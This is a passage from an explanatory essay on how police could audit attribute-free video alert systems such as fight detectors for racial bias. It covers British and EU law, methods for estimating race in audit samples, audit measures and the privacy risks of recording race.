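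Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, summarises the judges' reasoning that the duty matters because a policy that appears neutral may still turn out to affect one group more. This applies directly to attribute-free alerts. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in its blog post *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), expected the ruling to have significant implications for public-sector algorithms generally. A force that accepted a vendor's statement that its fight detector records no race, without enquiring further, would be in much the same position as South Wales Police.

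But the duty only covers how a force makes a decision, so a force could test its detector, find a gap, consider it seriously and still go ahead. A resident who objected to the result would then have to bring a claim of indirect discrimination.

### The planned British framework

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) asked whether a new law should extend beyond face recognition to other technologies, such as "inferential" technology, which analyses the body and its movements, and software that recognises clothing, bags or vehicles. Its example of inferential technology is software that alerts a police station when someone repeatedly paces a known suicide spot. JUSTICE (2026), a British legal charity, replied that the law should cover tools that classify, monitor or profile people as well as those that identify them.

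The government announced its plans on 4 November 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises to make clear that any technology used by law enforcement must undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The government's formal response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), describes a law for biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies".

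That wording could include a fight detector, but this will depend on the bill, which had not reached Parliament by 17 November. That day, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said they did not explain who would judge whether each technology was effective and acceptable. For now, the equality duty is the main legal reason for a British force to test a fight detector for bias.

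### What the EU's AI Act permits and requires

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religion or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover sorting by gender or age, and it exempts the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. Systems that categorise people by sensitive traits but are not banned count as high-risk, and their providers must examine their data for bias.

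A fight detector that doesn't classify people by race avoids these rules on categorisation. If it also doesn't identify people, infer emotions or intentions from their bodies, or profile suspects, it may fall outside the high-risk class. Its provider would then have no duty under the Act to look for bias. A product could therefore face less scrutiny because it reports no race, even if it makes more mistakes about one group than another.

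The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, amended the Act but left the ban on biometric categorisation unchanged. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), many of the duties for high-risk systems will start only in 2027 or 2028, so in late 2026 even providers of high-risk software may not yet have to check for bias under the Act.

The amendment did make checking for bias easier. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes race and health but not gender or age. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as police forces, and to providers and users of other AI systems. It states that these newly included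 organisations are not obliged to look for bias.

The permission applies only where the sensitive data are strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. The organisation has to secure the data, limit their reuse, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It also may not give other parties access to them. Read strictly, that last condition could prevent a police force from sending racially labelled clips to an outside auditor. The auditor might instead write the analysis software, have the force run it, and receive only the totals.

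### Why the alert log cannot answer the question

A log that lists only the camera, time, event and score of each alert doesn't show which group each false alarm involved. If the overall false positive rate is 2% and there are two groups of equal size, either group's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

A log of this kind can't be used by a claimant to show a disparity or by a police force to disprove one. This is a particular difficulty for American defendants who allege selective prosecution, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) that they must offer some evidence of similar people of other races whom the authorities did not prosecute.

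Adding race to the alerts would still not be enough. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), a police witness who had studied the alerts attributed the higher proportion of false ones among women to two watchlist faces with very generic features. The expert witness Anil Jain replied that nobody could assess gender bias without also analysing the match scores of men and women who had triggered no alert. The same applies to a fight detector. If many of one group's harmless clips score just below the threshold, lowering it slightly could produce a large gap in false alerts between groups, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier alerts alone.

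### Four ways to recover the missing information

The least intrusive method is the staged test with actors described earlier. If the actors describe themselves, the testers don't need to label any bystanders. But actors don't behave quite like people outside a bar on a Friday night, and a staged test can't show how often each group passes the cameras or what operators do with the alerts.

A force can also take a random sample of real footage and have people label it. This captures actual behaviour, but the labels are strangers' impressions. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) had three non-experts classify faces by skin type on a six-level dermatological scale. The annotators agreed so rarely on the two middle types that the researchers merged those categories. Those were clear pictures of faces, and street footage would be harder to classify.

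Random mistakes in labelling race tend to make a gap between groups look smaller. In the earlier example, the detector raised 66 false alarms about one group and 132 about the other, from 4,950 fight-free clips each. If annotators assigned 10% of each group to the other, regardless of what the software did, they would count about 73 and 125 false alarms, so a twofold difference would look like a 1.7-fold one. If annotators were more likely to label someone Black because the software had flagged a fight, the gap could look larger than it is, so they shouldn't know which clips caused alerts.

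Software can label more footage than people can, but it has errors of its own. Lafargue and colleagues estimated skin tone from colour using

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

where $L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ is the position between blue and yellow. They found that a single value could fit several skin types. On a street camera it would also vary with the lighting, and black-and-white night footage has no colour to measure. The team therefore trained a neural network on the human labels and developed statistical tests that allow for its mistakes.

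Which trait to label depends on the purpose of the test. Wang and colleagues point out that a trait closer to the cause of an error, such as skin type, may suit a technical test better than race, while a legal audit may need the protected attribute itself. Perceived race is the right label for testing whether an operator treats people differently, because the operator can't see how people describe themselves.

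Police can also link each alert to the stop report that follows, in which many forces already record race. This costs little and is the best way to measure what happens to people. But it leaves out alerts that didn't lead to a stop, and it mixes the software's effects with those of human decisions. In the last section's example, someone who saw only the stop reports might blame the detector for a threefold gap that people created.

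The fourth method estimates race from a name and address. American regulators have used a version of it to check lenders for discrimination. It combines the racial mix of people who have a surname with where each group lives:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{name, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{name})\,P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

Suppose half of the people with a surname are Black and half are white. If 1% of all Black residents and 0.25% of all white residents live in a particular area, someone there with that surname has an estimated 80% chance of being Black. The method suits plate readers and speed cameras because a plate can be traced to a registered owner, though the owner may not have been driving. It doesn't work for unidentified pedestrians, and identifying people just to estimate their race would be a serious intrusion.

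A hypothetical example shows how such estimates go wrong. Two neighbourhoods are of equal size, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black. An auditor who knows only people's addresses either counts everyone as part of their neighbourhood's racial majority or divides each alert between racial groups in proportion to their share of the neighbourhood. The table gives the share of people who receive an alert.

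| | Black residents | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the neighbourhood affects alerts** | | |
| True rate | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Counting everyone as the majority | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Splitting by racial mix | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| **Only race affects alerts** | | |
| True rate | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Counting everyone as the majority | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Splitting by racial mix | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Counting everyone as the majority makes a twofold gap appear fourfold in the first case and a fourfold gap appear twofold in the second. Splitting the alerts measures the gap exactly when neighbours of different races are equally likely to receive one. When they aren't, it makes a fourfold gap appear to be about 1.5-fold.

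### What a sound audit would count

A force could run a staged test before buying the software and then audit it in use. The audit needs four measures, because each can reveal a problem the others miss.

| Measure, by group | Where the figures come from | Possible causes of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Labelled false alerts and a random sample of footage | Biased labels, poor detection, harmless habits that resemble the target |
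| Precision | Independent reviewers' judgement of each alert | Unequal errors, or different rates of the real event |
| False alerts per person per year | Error rates, pedestrian or traffic counts, travel surveys | Camera locations, or unequal errors |
| Outcomes after alerts | Operators' decisions linked to dispatch and stop records | Decisions by operators and officers |

Reviewers can estimate the first measure without labelling every clip. In the example of 10,000 clips, they would check all 278 alerts and find the 198 false ones. They would then label a random sample of 1,000 clips to estimate how often each group appears, excluding the few that show fights. If the groups appeared equally often in the sample, and 132 of the false alerts concerned group B, its false positive rate would be about 2.7%, with a range of 2.5% to 2.8% after the usual allowance for sampling error. The reviewers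 would have looked at fewer than 1,300 clips instead of 10,000.

The reviewers should be independent of the vendor and the control room, and shouldn't know how the operator responded to each alert. The auditor should also keep the scores of the sampled clips that caused no alert, so the force can check whether a different threshold would widen the gap. The auditor should present results for each camera alongside those for the whole city, since the two can give very different impressions, as they did in Chicago.

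Measuring false alerts per person could easily become intrusive. An exact measurement would require following individuals from camera to camera for a year, which would be worse than most of the problems the audit is meant to find. Combining counts at each camera with a travel survey would give a rougher figure without tracking anyone.

The force should decide before the audit how large a gap would lead it to change the software or switch it off. Precision and error rates usually can't all be equal across groups that differ in how often the event happens, so a force that waited for the results could pick whichever measure looked best. It should also repeat the audit after any major update or change of threshold. Where there are few alerts, as in Oak Park, it may need to combine data from several years or towns before it can compare groups.

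Audit data should stay in a separate system. Each clip would get a random number, and only the auditor would hold the key linking it to the police record. Annotators would receive the clip without names or case details. Their labels would never reach the detector, the operators or the officers. The auditor would publish totals, combining very small groups, and then delete the labels. The law should prohibit investigators from using the labels, because a department's policy might not withstand a court order.

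### Whether recording race is too dangerous

Privacy advocates have good reason to object to collecting this information. People on a public street haven't agreed to let anyone classify them by race. Once labels exist, someone may use them for searches, and software trained to label race for an audit could become a product like IBM's skin-tone search. Even totals can be dangerous. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the government detailed local counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army plan their removal to internment camps.

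The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 Europe's data protection authorities commented on the proposed EU amendment, recommending that it allow the use of sensitive data for bias checks only where strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and with robust safeguards. The final text includes the strict necessity test and a list of safeguards.

But police already hold the footage, and anyone who watches it can see people's apparent race. Without race labels, an operator can still act on what they see, but residents can't learn whether the operator treats groups differently. Labels add danger mainly by making race searchable. The labels on these 1,300 clips add little, because nobody can link them to a name and the auditor soon deletes them.

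This reply is convincing for staged tests and small samples, but much less so for software that labels everyone who passes a camera. A permanent classifier would give the police the capability that attribute-free systems are supposed to leave out, and testers can answer most of the same questions with a random sample. If a force has a recent record of targeting one group, letting it hold even a sample may be too risky. An independent body could hold the sample instead where the law allows, or the force could start with a staged test, which would at least show whether the detector responds differently to the same shove.
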